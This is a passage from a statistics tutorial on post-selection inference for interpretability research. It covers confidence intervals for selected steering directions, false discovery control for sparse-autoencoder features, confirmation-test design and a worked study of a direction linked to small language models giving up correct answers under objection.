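Post-selection inference gives confidence intervals and tests that remain valid when a researcher has used the data to decide what to report. The choice among its several methods depends first on the estimand.

### Three possible estimands

Suppose a researcher scores 160 candidates and picks a direction from layer 14. The researcher might want to estimate any of these quantities:

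1. the true effect of the layer-14 direction
2. the largest true effect among the 160 candidates
3. the average true effect of the directions that the same procedure would pick from new selection sets

In the previous section's example with 32 selection prompts, the second quantity averaged 0.24 and the third averaged 0.17. The direction picked in a particular study might have a true effect of 0.10 or 0.22.

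Most claims about directions concern the true effect of the candidate that did best in the sample. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) distinguishes this from the effect of the candidate whose true effect is largest, because we know which candidate did best in the sample but not which is truly best. Identifying the truly best candidate is a separate problem, with its own methods for inference on ranks.

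To estimate the third quantity, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the researcher picks a direction using four fifths of the prompts, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for testing. The five selected directions may differ, so the average result describes the procedure, not the layer-14 direction. The five selections also use mostly the same prompts, so treating the results as independent can understate the uncertainty.

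### The naive interval

Suppose the best of the 160 candidates scores 0.42 and the runner-up scores 0.40. Each score has a standard error of 0.05, about what 100 prompts give for a rate near 50%. Assume for now that the errors are independent.

The usual 95% interval for the winner is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.32 to 0.52. If the researcher had chosen this direction in advance, intervals computed this way would contain the true effect in 95% of studies. For a winner, the coverage can be far lower. If all 160 candidates have the same true effect, the interval contains it only when the largest of the 160 errors is below 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 0.975¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.7% of studies. García Rasines (2023), in the lecture course *Selective Inference*, plots how the coverage of 90% intervals falls as the number of equally good candidates grows to 100. But if one candidate is much better than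 the rest, the usual interval is nearly correct.

### Testing the winner on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher chooses the direction on the selection set and computes an ordinary confidence interval from the confirmation set. Errors in the confirmation set did not affect the choice, so the interval has its usual coverage whatever rule the researcher used to choose the direction. The two sets must be independent, and the confirmation prompts must come from the population that the claim is about.

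With 100 fresh prompts, the standard error is again 0.05 and the half-width is about 0.10. If the direction now scores 0.35, the interval is 0.25 to 0.45, calculated without the original 0.42. The lower limit also applies to the best of the 160 effects, because that effect is at least as large as the chosen direction's, but the upper limit applies only to the chosen direction.

Splitting is less attractive when only 100 prompts are available. With 50 in each set, the standard error rises to 0.07 and the half-width to 0.14, and the choice of direction becomes noisier. An ordinary split also ignores the evidence about the size of the effect that remains in the selection set after the direction is chosen. As Andrews and colleagues explain, the statisticians William Fithian, Dennis Sun and Jonathan Taylor proved that tests using this remaining evidence are never less powerful than the split test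 and are sometimes more powerful. The best such methods are hard to compute, so Andrews and colleagues offer simpler ones that still improve on splitting.

### Simultaneous intervals

Another remedy is to widen the intervals so that, in 95% of studies, all 160 contain their true effects. The interval for the chosen direction is then valid no matter how the researcher chose that direction.

The Bonferroni correction does this by allowing each interval an error rate of 0.05/160. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.60, and the winner's interval becomes 0.42 ± 0.18, or 0.24 to 0.60. This works for any correlation between the candidates, but it is wider than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar scores. The researcher can estimate a smaller multiplier from the permutation distribution of the maximum:

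1. As in the previous section, take each candidate's change on each prompt and subtract its average.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of all 160 values for that prompt.
3. Divide each candidate's new average by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value among the 160.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values replaces 3.60.

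Flipping all the values for a prompt together preserves the correlations between candidates. If the 160 candidates behave like 20 independent ones, the multiplier is about 3.02 and the interval is 0.27 to 0.57. The method is approximate and needs a fairly large number of independent prompts. To test only whether any candidate has an effect, the researcher can skip the subtraction in step 1, assuming the changes would be symmetric around zero if there were no effect.

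Simultaneous intervals can also cover informal choices. García Rasines notes that the version for regression models stays valid even if the analyst makes subjective decisions or changes their mind, as long as the correction includes every model that could have been chosen. The same applies to directions, so a researcher who tried six strengths for each of 160 directions has to correct for all 960 edits.

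If all 160 intervals contain their true effects, then the largest true effect also lies between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit. With equal standard errors, both limits come from the top-scoring direction, so the researcher can say that the best effect is between 0.24 and 0.60. But this interval is still centred on the inflated score of 0.42, and it is just as wide when that direction scores far above the rest.

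### Conditioning on the win

Conditional inference considers only hypothetical repetitions of the study in which the same direction is selected. The main result comes from a 2016 paper by Jason Lee, Dennis Sun, Yuekai Sun and Jonathan Taylor on variable selection in regression. It applies when the scores have normal errors with known covariances and the selection rule can be written as linear inequalities, such as "the first score is higher than the second". The selected direction's score then follows a normal distribution with one or both ends cut off.

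In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The direction won because its score X was above the runner-up's 0.40.
2. Given the runner-up's score and the win, X follows a normal distribution with mean μ (the true effect) and standard deviation 0.05, cut off below 0.40.
3. The chance that such a score is at least 0.42 is

p(μ) = [1 − Φ((0.42 − μ)/0.05)] / [1 − Φ((0.40 − μ)/0.05)]

4. The 95% interval contains every μ for which p(μ) is between 0.025 and 0.975.

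| True effect μ | Chance of at least 0.42, no cut-off | Chance of at least 0.40, no cut-off | p(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.046 | 5.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.025 |
| 0.347 | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.50 |
| 0.507 | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.975 |

The interval is therefore about −0.05 to 0.51. The estimate in the middle row, 0.35, is equally likely to be too high or too low, so it is a fairer summary than 0.42.

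The interval includes zero, even though the score is 8.4 standard errors above it, because the method conditions on the direction having won. A direction with no effect would almost never reach 0.40, but after conditioning, the improbability of winning no longer counts as evidence and only the margin of 0.02 does. If the true effect were zero, 3.6% of wins would have at least this margin, which is above the 2.5% cut-off. The interval is not a reason to doubt that the direction has an effect, since the simultaneous interval from the same data easily excludes zero.

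The other 158 candidates don't affect the calculation because they all scored below 0.40. If the runner-up had scored 0.30, the interval would have been 0.31 to 0.52, almost the same as the naive one.

Correlation between the candidates also changes the answer a lot. If the errors of the top two have correlation r, the runner-up's score equals rX + Z, where X is the first direction's score and Z is unrelated to X. The first direction is selected if X > rX + Z, which is equivalent to X > Z/(1 − r).

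| Correlation r | Z = 0.40 − 0.42r | Cut-off Z/(1 − r) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the two directions share most of their error, and the shared part had little influence on which of them won. Researchers usually test all candidates on the same prompts, so the interval calculated by assuming independent errors may be too wide. But every candidate has its own cut-off, and the highest one applies. If a third direction scored 0.35 and its errors were unrelated to the winner's, the cut-off would be 0.35 instead of 0.22.

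### How a veto changes the calculation

When the selection procedure includes a veto, the chosen direction must pass the veto and outscore the other candidates that passed.

Suppose the veto requires a positive addition estimate, the runner-up, which scored 0.40, fails it, and the best remaining rival scored 0.30. If removal and addition errors are unrelated, and the candidates' errors are independent, the cut-off falls to 0.30 and the interval is 0.31 to 0.52. This interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the veto beforehand, because discarding the runner-up after seeing how much it widens the interval is another choice made from the data.

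If the two errors are correlated, the inference must also account for the winner having passed the veto. Suppose its addition estimate is V = 0.03, with a standard error of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5 with X. Then V = 0.5X + W, where W is unrelated to X and equals 0.03 − 0.21 = −0.18. The direction passes the veto only if 0.5X − 0.18 > 0, or X > 0.36. Beating the rival requires only X > 0.30, so the cut-off is 0.36 and the interval is 0.25 to 0.52.

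With a correlation of −0.5, W is 0.24 and the direction passes the veto only if X < 0.48. The distribution is now cut off at both 0.30 and 0.48, and the interval is 0.31 to 0.59. The upper limit is higher than the naive one because the veto would have removed this direction if chance had raised its removal score to 0.48 or more.

Andrews and colleagues extend their method to other conditions of this kind, such as reporting a winner only if it significantly outperforms a benchmark. The researcher must be able to state each condition exactly. If someone dropped a layer because its outputs "looked odd", that decision can't be written as an inequality in the formula, so splitting the data or using simultaneous intervals is safer.

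### Hybrid intervals for winners

Conditional intervals can be extremely wide when the top candidates are close, while simultaneous intervals are too wide when one candidate is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues combine the two:

1. Compute a simultaneous interval with a small error rate. They suggest a tenth of the total, which is 0.5% for a 95% interval. With 160 independent candidates, the multiplier is 4.16 and the interval is 0.21 to 0.63.
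2. Repeat the conditional calculation with the added condition that the true effect lies in this first interval. The score then has to be above 0.40 and also within 0.21 of μ.
3. Use cut-offs of 2.26% and 97.74% instead of 2.5% and 97.5%, to allow for the chance that the first interval missed the true effect.

The hybrid interval is 0.21 to 0.51, with the same central estimate of 0.35. It is narrower here than both the conditional and the Bonferroni intervals.

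The narrower interval has a weaker guarantee. A conditional interval has 95% coverage for each direction that might win, among the studies in which it wins. Hybrid and simultaneous intervals have 95% coverage averaged over all possible winners. If a mediocre direction wins only in rare studies where its error is huge, these intervals may miss its true effect in most of those studies, as Andrews and colleagues show in a simulation with two candidates.

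They also apply the methods to a field experiment on charitable giving. A charity had sent letters to 50,083 past donors. Some letters contained no offer to match donations, and the rest contained one of 36 versions of that offer. The best version raised an average of $1.52 per person and the second best raised $1.51.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Median length in simulations | Coverage in simulations |
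|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 | $1.88 | 92% |
| Simultaneous | none | $0.40 to $2.63 | $3.08 | 100% |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 | $5.91 | 97% |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 | $2.56 | 97% |

The conditional estimate is negative, which is impossible for a donation. This is an extreme case of the problem in the example comparing 0.42 with 0.40, and Andrews and colleagues note that conditional intervals have infinite expected length. The naive estimate was too high in practically every simulation, by a median of $0.61, even though the naive interval's coverage was almost acceptable at 92%. Any method that assumes normal errors would also have difficulty with these data, because each version of the offer brought in only about 20 donations, and it would have the same difficulty with an edit tested on a rare behaviour.

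### Data thinning

Data thinning splits the scores themselves instead of the prompts. The researcher adds random noise to each score and uses the noisy scores to choose a direction. If X is a score with standard error σ and ζ is artificial noise with the same standard deviation, the two parts are

selection score = X + cζ

test score = X − ζ/c

The covariance of the two parts is σ² − σ² = 0, so with normal errors they are independent, and an ordinary confidence interval around the chosen direction's test score is valid. The standard error of the test score is σ√(1 + 1/c²), so a larger c makes the interval narrower, but it also makes the choice of direction noisier.

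With c = 1 in the example, the noise might be −0.01 for the winner and +0.03 for the runner-up. Their selection scores are then 0.41 and 0.43, so the researcher picks the runner-up. Its test score is 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37, and the interval is 0.37 ± 0.14, or 0.23 to 0.51. Noise of this size reverses the order of these two directions about 39% of the time.

Thinning needs only the 160 scores and the covariances of their errors, whereas splitting needs individual prompts. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, notes that thinning can therefore handle a winner's curse problem with a single observation per candidate, where splitting is impossible. It adds that thinning works only for certain families of distributions and may be unusable when quantities such as the variance are unknown. For correlated candidates, the added noise must have the same correlations as the errors, which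 published tables of scores rarely report. The researcher should also fix the random seed in advance, because drawing new noise until a favourite direction wins would make the inference invalid.

In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare thinning and related methods with intervals that are widened but still centred on the biased score. For a fair comparison, they used the same noisy selection rule for both methods in each test. One test was a winner's curse problem in which every candidate had the same true mean. An existing widening method gave much wider intervals than data fission, a relative of thinning, for every number of candidates and amount of noise they tried. In the two cases they examined more closely, even the narrowest possible interval centred on the biased score was wider on average than the data fission interval. That narrowest interval can't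 be computed in practice because it depends on the true means.

Their other two tests gave more mixed results. When they selected the largest of several weighted combinations of the data, a practical widened interval was usually wider than a conditional one, but the ideal widened interval was narrower than the conditional one. When they selected regression coefficients, thinning often beat the ideal widened interval, depending on the noise and the true coefficients.

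This is a good argument against widening when the researcher is willing to add noise to the selection. It is weaker against the simultaneous intervals above, which let the researcher keep the actual top scorer. With 160 independent candidates, thinning at c = 1 gives a half-width of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for Bonferroni. If the candidates behave like 20 independent ones, the simultaneous half-width is 0.15, so thinning narrows the interval only slightly. Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari proved that for any conditional method, some unconditional multiple-testing procedure on the full set of hypotheses does at least as well. Perry and colleagues reply that the theorem covers a different setting, which includes inference about candidates that were not selected.

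### Claiming many features at once

Sometimes a researcher wants to report a whole list of directions, for example all sparse-autoencoder features related to sentiment. A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false claim, which may be too strict for a list of a hundred. The usual alternative is to control the false discovery rate (FDR):

FDR = the expected value of (false claims / all claims)

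where the proportion counts as zero if there are no claims.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy imitates its feature's correlations with the others but provides no extra information about the label. The study used 4,096 film-review sentences and a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Of the 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, without looking at the labels, and then proceeded as follows:

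1. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 features.
2. Train a logistic regression on all 1,024 variables to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1.
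5. Claim every feature with W ≥ t.

Step 4 works because a useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by at least t estimates how many useless ones win by at least t. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have given 13/129, which is just over 0.1.

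Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% limits the average proportion of false positives over many repetitions of a study, but not the proportion in any single list. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which is a common misreading of this guarantee. If nine studies out of ten produced lists without errors and the tenth produced a list made up entirely of errors, the rate would still be 10%. A researcher who wants to limit the errors in one list needs a method that bounds their proportion with high probability. The guarantee also applies only to the complete list. If someone picks the ten most interesting features out of the 129, more than 10% of those may be false on average.

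Two other conclusions in the study go too far. It treats the 383 features that did not pass as carrying no signal, but a feature can fail because the test was not sensitive enough. It also argues that the signal is real because the claimed features' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. Features were claimed only if their W was at least 0.158, so the ratio would be large even if all the values were noise. This is the circular analysis described in the previous section.

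The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the features correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution, although sparse-autoencoder features are often exactly zero, and one of the top ten was active on only 5% of sentences. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of assuming the wrong feature distribution as an open question about knockoffs. Enkhbayar's study also measures association with the label and makes no edits, so it cannot show that Pythia uses any of the 129 features, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

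For removal or addition tests, a researcher can control the FDR more simply with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 160 p-values and a target of 10%, the researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/160, and claims the k directions with the smallest p-values. For example, the researcher can claim eight directions only if the eighth smallest p-value is at most 0.005. The procedure is valid for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. But eight claims from neighbouring layers may all refer to the same direction.

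Maleki and colleagues call for more work on such corrections in interpretability, where researchers may screen thousands of neurons and base their findings on small sets of examples.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

All the intervals so far assume the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. People often look at the results after 100 prompts and run more if the effect isn't yet significant. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive.

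Asiaee (2026) addresses this in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July. The method starts with a declared estimand:

θ = the average of Y(X, I) when X comes from 𝒟 and I comes from Π

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of prompts, Π is the distribution of edits, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For a removal test, Π might put all its weight on a single edit, such as removing the layer-14 direction at every token, and Y might be 1 if the behaviour stops and 0 otherwise. For an addition test, Π could give equal weight to five strengths.

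Declaring Π matters because the result can depend heavily on it. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a small network for recognising handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. Each test replaced a random selection of internal values with those from another image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

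The second part is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain θ. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. For a fixed n, it gives a half-width of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the error rate. To allow repeated checks, Asiaee replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error rates add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any interval misses θ is at most δ.

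The protection makes the interval much wider at first. With 100 prompts, the half-width is 0.14 for a fixed sample size and 0.26 for the sequence, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary interval based on the normal distribution when the rate is near 50%.

A second version, based on betting, is usually much narrower. For each possible value m of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the true average is not m. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the stake λ is chosen before the score is seen. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The 95% interval contains the values of m for which the money is still below 20 units. For example, if every score is 1, a gambler betting against m = 0.5 with a stake of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.25 each time and passes 20 units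 after 14 prompts, so the interval excludes 0.5.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when the circuit's activations were copied into a run on altered text. The largest circuit, with 13 attention heads, recovered 97% on average. Using the betting sequence, Asiaee could conclude after 102 prompts that the true average was at least 90%, while the Hoeffding sequence required 1,875. The difference was this large because the scores varied little, and it would be smaller for a direction that works on half the prompts and fails on the rest.

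A researcher may also want to study some edits more closely, such as those at the highest strength, where the model tends to break down. Running more of those tests would by itself change the quantity being estimated, so Asiaee weights each result by the probability of its edit under Π divided by the probability with which the researcher sampled that edit. If edits at the highest strength make up 20% of Π but 60% of the tests, each of their results gets a weight of one third. In the experiments, it usually took longer to establish that a simplified network was accurate with this targeted sampling.

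None of this corrects for having chosen the direction from the data. The basic guarantee covers a single estimand fixed in advance, and Asiaee warns that intervals for the best of K candidates are too optimistic without a correction. The options are to divide δ by K, stop testing clearly weak candidates early, or use a version of FDR control that permits repeated looks. With the Hoeffding sequence at 1,000 prompts per candidate, dividing δ by 160 increases the half-width only from 0.095 to 0.107, because the half-width depends on the logarithm of δ and was already large.

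Asiaee's checklist also allows uncorrected intervals if the researcher clearly labels them as post-selection and optimistic. This is honest, but the reader still has no valid interval. It would be better to choose the direction first, then start a new confidence sequence for it on fresh prompts. The new sequence needs no correction for the search. Even then, the certificate covers only the declared score and distributions, so it does not correct for a flawed judge.

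### Choosing a method by cost

When new prompts are easy to get, splitting is usually the best choice. Scoring 160 candidates on 100 prompts takes 16,000 edited runs of the model. Testing the winner on 400 new prompts takes 400 edited runs and 400 unedited ones, which adds 5% to the number of runs and gives a confidence interval with a half-width of about 0.05. Getting the same half-width from Bonferroni intervals would require scoring all 160 candidates on about 1,350 prompts each, or 216,000 edited runs. Splitting also requires no covariances and no exact description of the vetoes. Many researchers generate prompts from templates or draw them from large public datasets, so they have little reason to use a more complicated method.

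The calculation changes when prompts are scarce, for example because experts have to write them or because they come from a few real incidents. With 100 prompts in total, an even split gives an interval with a half-width of 0.14. In the example with 160 independent candidates, the hybrid interval is only slightly wider, running from 0.21 to 0.51, and the researcher can use all 100 prompts to choose the direction, which makes a good choice more likely.

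The best of the other methods depends on the scores and the claim. If one direction scores several standard errors above the rest, or its errors are highly correlated with theirs, the conditional interval is close to the naive one and hard to improve on. If the leading candidates are nearly tied and their errors are not closely related, the hybrid interval avoids the very large widths that conditioning can produce. Simultaneous intervals suit researchers who want to estimate the best effect or who made choices they cannot write down as a rule. Thinning is useful when only summary scores are available.

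Maleki and colleagues describe a similar trade-off across high-dimensional statistics, where conditional methods often rely on strict assumptions and methods with weaker assumptions tend to give wider intervals. With 100 prompts and 160 candidates, the assumptions of normal errors and known covariances are doubtful, so a researcher who relies on them should check the coverage in simulations with similar data. The researcher should also choose the method before seeing the results, because computing all five intervals and reporting the narrowest would be another selection from the data.

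## Designing a confirmation test

Testing the winner on fresh prompts gives a valid interval only if the researcher settles the test before looking at those prompts. The decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Freeze the direction, the layers and tokens to edit, the strength and the metric.
2. State the estimand and the smallest effect that would matter.
3. Choose the held-out data, and decide what counts as one independent observation.
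4. Fix the controls and the rules for deciding whether the claim has passed.
5. Run the test once and report every outcome.

Pre-registration means putting this plan in a public, time-stamped document before collecting or opening the data. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes one practice that pre-registration is meant to prevent, in which a researcher sees an interesting result, writes a hypothesis to fit it, and presents the hypothesis as a prediction. Such a result is more likely to be a false positive than the reader would think. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, notes that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS piloted pre-registered submissions in 2020 and 2021, and that reviewers judged each plan before the results were known. Several studies below use a lighter version, where researchers commit the plan to a code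 repository without prior review.

### Freezing the edit and the measurement

The researcher should save the direction as a file of numbers, along with the code that applies the edit and scores the answers. Settings that seem too minor to record can change the result. For example, Aamir and Bin Adil, whose study is the worked case below, ran the same model at three levels of numerical precision and found that lowering the precision changed the judge's verdict on 10–12% of conversations.

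The definition of the outcome matters even more, because choosing it after seeing the results can determine the conclusion. In one comparison, Aamir and Bin Adil asked whether emotional objections or plain ones more often made Qwen2.5-1.5B give up a correct answer. When only switches to a wrong answer counted, emotional objections seemed less effective (odds ratio 0.41). When withdrawn answers also counted, they seemed more effective (odds ratio 1.47, not significant).

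Mistakes in the code are best found before the freeze. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to code the removal of one attention head that instead removes a mixture of all the heads, because it acts after the attention block has combined their outputs.

The plan should also list the pilot tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for reporting how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. With this information, readers can more easily spot searches that would otherwise be hidden.

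Modgil, who studied networks that model fluid flow, locked the test data with code in two of three studies. The loading program opened the data only if the plan was committed and unmodified. Modgil had also recorded a digital fingerprint of every network so that nobody could swap in a better one later.

### The estimand and the smallest effect that matters

An estimand for a removal test specifies the edit, the prompts and the outcome. For Aamir and Bin Adil, it is the change in the share of conversations in which the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. Removing the direction can also change the model's first answer, so they compare only questions that the model first answers correctly both with and without the edit. The comparison is fair for those questions, but it does not cover questions where the edit made the first answer wrong.

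The smallest effect that matters depends on the purpose. A developer might not bother with an edit that prevents fewer than 5 flips per 100 conversations, while someone studying the mechanism might care about 2. Without such a figure, a researcher can't tell whether a significant effect in a very large test is trivial, or whether a null result rules out anything of interest.

Planning the sample size from the selection-set score tends to make the confirmation test too small. In the earlier example with 32 selection prompts, the winner's score averaged 0.33, while its true effect averaged 0.17. A test with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.33 has only about 30% power to detect one of 0.17.

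### What to hold out and resample

A thousand outputs contain less information than they seem to if they come from a hundred questions. Suppose each question has m outputs, and the results for two outputs on the same question have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten outputs per question and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the thousand outputs provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. Resampling whole questions, keeping each question's outputs together, accounts for the correlation between them.

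A large total number of evaluations can obscure how many problems were tested under each condition. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses separate data to construct directions, choose among them and test them. It reports 68,096 paired steering evaluations across 236 conditions, and the same problem may appear under several conditions. The evidence for each condition comes from either 256 or 512 problems.

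The right unit depends on how far the claim is supposed to reach:

| Claim | Unit to hold out and resample |
|---|---|
| The edit works on new questions, with the same wordings and model | Questions |
| It works with other wordings | Prompt templates |
| It works if someone trains the network again | Training runs |
| It works in language models generally | Separately developed models |

Adding more questions cannot make up for having too few templates. If the true effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over five templates has a standard error of at least 5/√5 ≈ 2.2 points, even with unlimited questions. Wording can change a result substantially, as Aamir and Bin Adil found when they repeated their own earlier work. With one sentence for each type of objection, Llama-3.2-1B had shown a large difference between emotional and plain objections (odds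 ratio 4.0). With five wordings of each, the odds ratio was 0.86 and not significant.

A confirmation test also needs to account for differences between training runs. Modgil divided simulated flows by trajectory because successive frames of one flow are nearly identical. But the confidence intervals in the first two studies resample only trajectories, not the three training runs, so they can't be used to predict the result of a new run. In the third study, Modgil searched five new runs for a direction that changes the shape of the flow pattern and found such a direction in three. The exact 95% interval for the underlying success rate is 15% to 95%.

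Models can also be related. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones. An effect found in all three is therefore weaker evidence of generality than one found in three separately trained models.

### Controls and decision rules

The plan for a confirmation test has to specify the number of random controls, how to match them to the candidate direction, and how far the candidate must exceed them.

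*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* runs a confirmation test for a copying task in GPT-2 small. It selects the five heads whose removal has the largest effect on discovery data, then compares their average effect on held-out data with that of 1,000 random draws of other heads and 1,000 draws matched by layer. The five heads had p = 0.001 in both comparisons, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. However, the evidence that these heads mattered specifically for copying was not robust. A plan should therefore have separate rules for concluding that a component matters and that it matters for a particular task.

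The rules should also cover tests that go wrong. If the positive control fails, the result for the candidate is neither a success nor a failure. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, labels predictions whose test did not work "unscoreable" and never converts them into passes or failures.

### Reporting every outcome

*Natural Ungrokking* lists every registered prediction with its outcome. Its plan also named falsifiers, which are results that would count against a claim, and the paper reports that two of the seven applicable ones occurred. A complete list lets readers judge a success against the number of attempts.

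Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical errors in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, a direction and the pass criteria, then froze their predictions before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed.

Researchers often notice something unexpected in the confirmation data, and they can report it as long as they label it. Modgil calls a result confirmatory if the rule was fixed in advance and applied once to sealed data, exploratory if it came from exploration data, and post hoc if the analysis was chosen after seeing the results it concerns. An analysis of sealed data can therefore still be post hoc. Modgil's plan required the shape direction to be found in four of five runs. It was found in three, so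 the paper reports the hypothesis as only partially supported. A rule written afterwards could have required only a majority, which would have made three out of five a success.

### A worked case: giving in to objections

In their search for a direction behind capitulation (dropping a correct answer because the user objects), Aamir and Bin Adil registered six hypotheses, the rules for judging them and the order of the runs before collecting data. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The experiment worked as follows:

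1. The model answers a quiz question from a pool of 568. The main analysis uses questions it gets right.
2. The user objects in one of four ways: plainly, by citing an authority, by expressing distress, or by mentioning what other people think.
3. A language model judges the second answer. A change from correct to incorrect is a flip, and an answer that stays correct is a hold.
4. For each question with both outcomes, the researchers subtract the average hidden state before a hold from the average before a flip. The candidate direction is the average of these differences.

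Taking differences within questions prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. To score each question's conversations, the researchers use a direction computed without that question. This leave-one-question-out scoring matters a great deal with so few examples. In a pilot for their earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a direction computed from 52 conversations about 13 questions had an AUROC of 0.814 on those same conversations. Such overfitting was to be expected with about 30 times as many dimensions as examples. Under the full protocol, the AUROC was at most 0.58.

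A direction passed the pre-registered gate if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. The researchers shuffled the flip and hold labels 20 times, only within each question. The table shows the results at each model's best layer.

| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
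| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

The positive control used the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. This direction reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, which rules out a broken pipeline, but the task is too easy to show whether the method would find a subtle signal. Leaving out questions protects against overfitting the direction, but the gate does not correct for choosing the best of about thirty layers, which slightly inflates the score. Llama-3.1-8B passed by 0.010, so this inflation could have decided its result.

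The search over attention heads did correct for testing many heads. The researchers shuffled the labels 200 times, recorded the best head's AUROC each time, and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, twelve of the 784 heads exceeded the threshold of 0.821, and the best scored 0.840.

The model nevertheless failed the gate for heads, because the plan also required each head to exceed its own shuffled average by two standard deviations. Some heads' shuffled scores varied so much that this threshold was nearly impossible to reach, and for the best head it was 0.924. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the registered verdict as the main result and reported the corrected threshold alone as a sensitivity analysis. This is the right way to handle a bad rule, because readers can see both the failure and the reason for it.

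They then removed the residual-stream direction at every layer and measured flips on held-out questions. They did this for two directions that had passed the gate and, as a negative control, for one that had failed.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (marginal pass) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
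| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

The first result is good evidence that removal reduces flips in Qwen2.5-7B, by about a quarter. Withdrawn answers did not become more common, so they do not explain the reduction. Aamir and Bin Adil go further and conclude that the other two directions have no effect, and that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction has a causal effect.

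### Comparing the three directions

One interval excludes zero and another includes it, but this does not show that the two effects differ. To test that, a researcher has to estimate the difference itself. The width of a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors, which gives standard errors of 1.81 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.04 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the strong direction and the rejected one,

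difference = −4.8 − (−2.1) = −2.7

standard error = √(1.81² + 2.04²) ≈ 2.73

z = −2.7 / 2.73 ≈ −1.0

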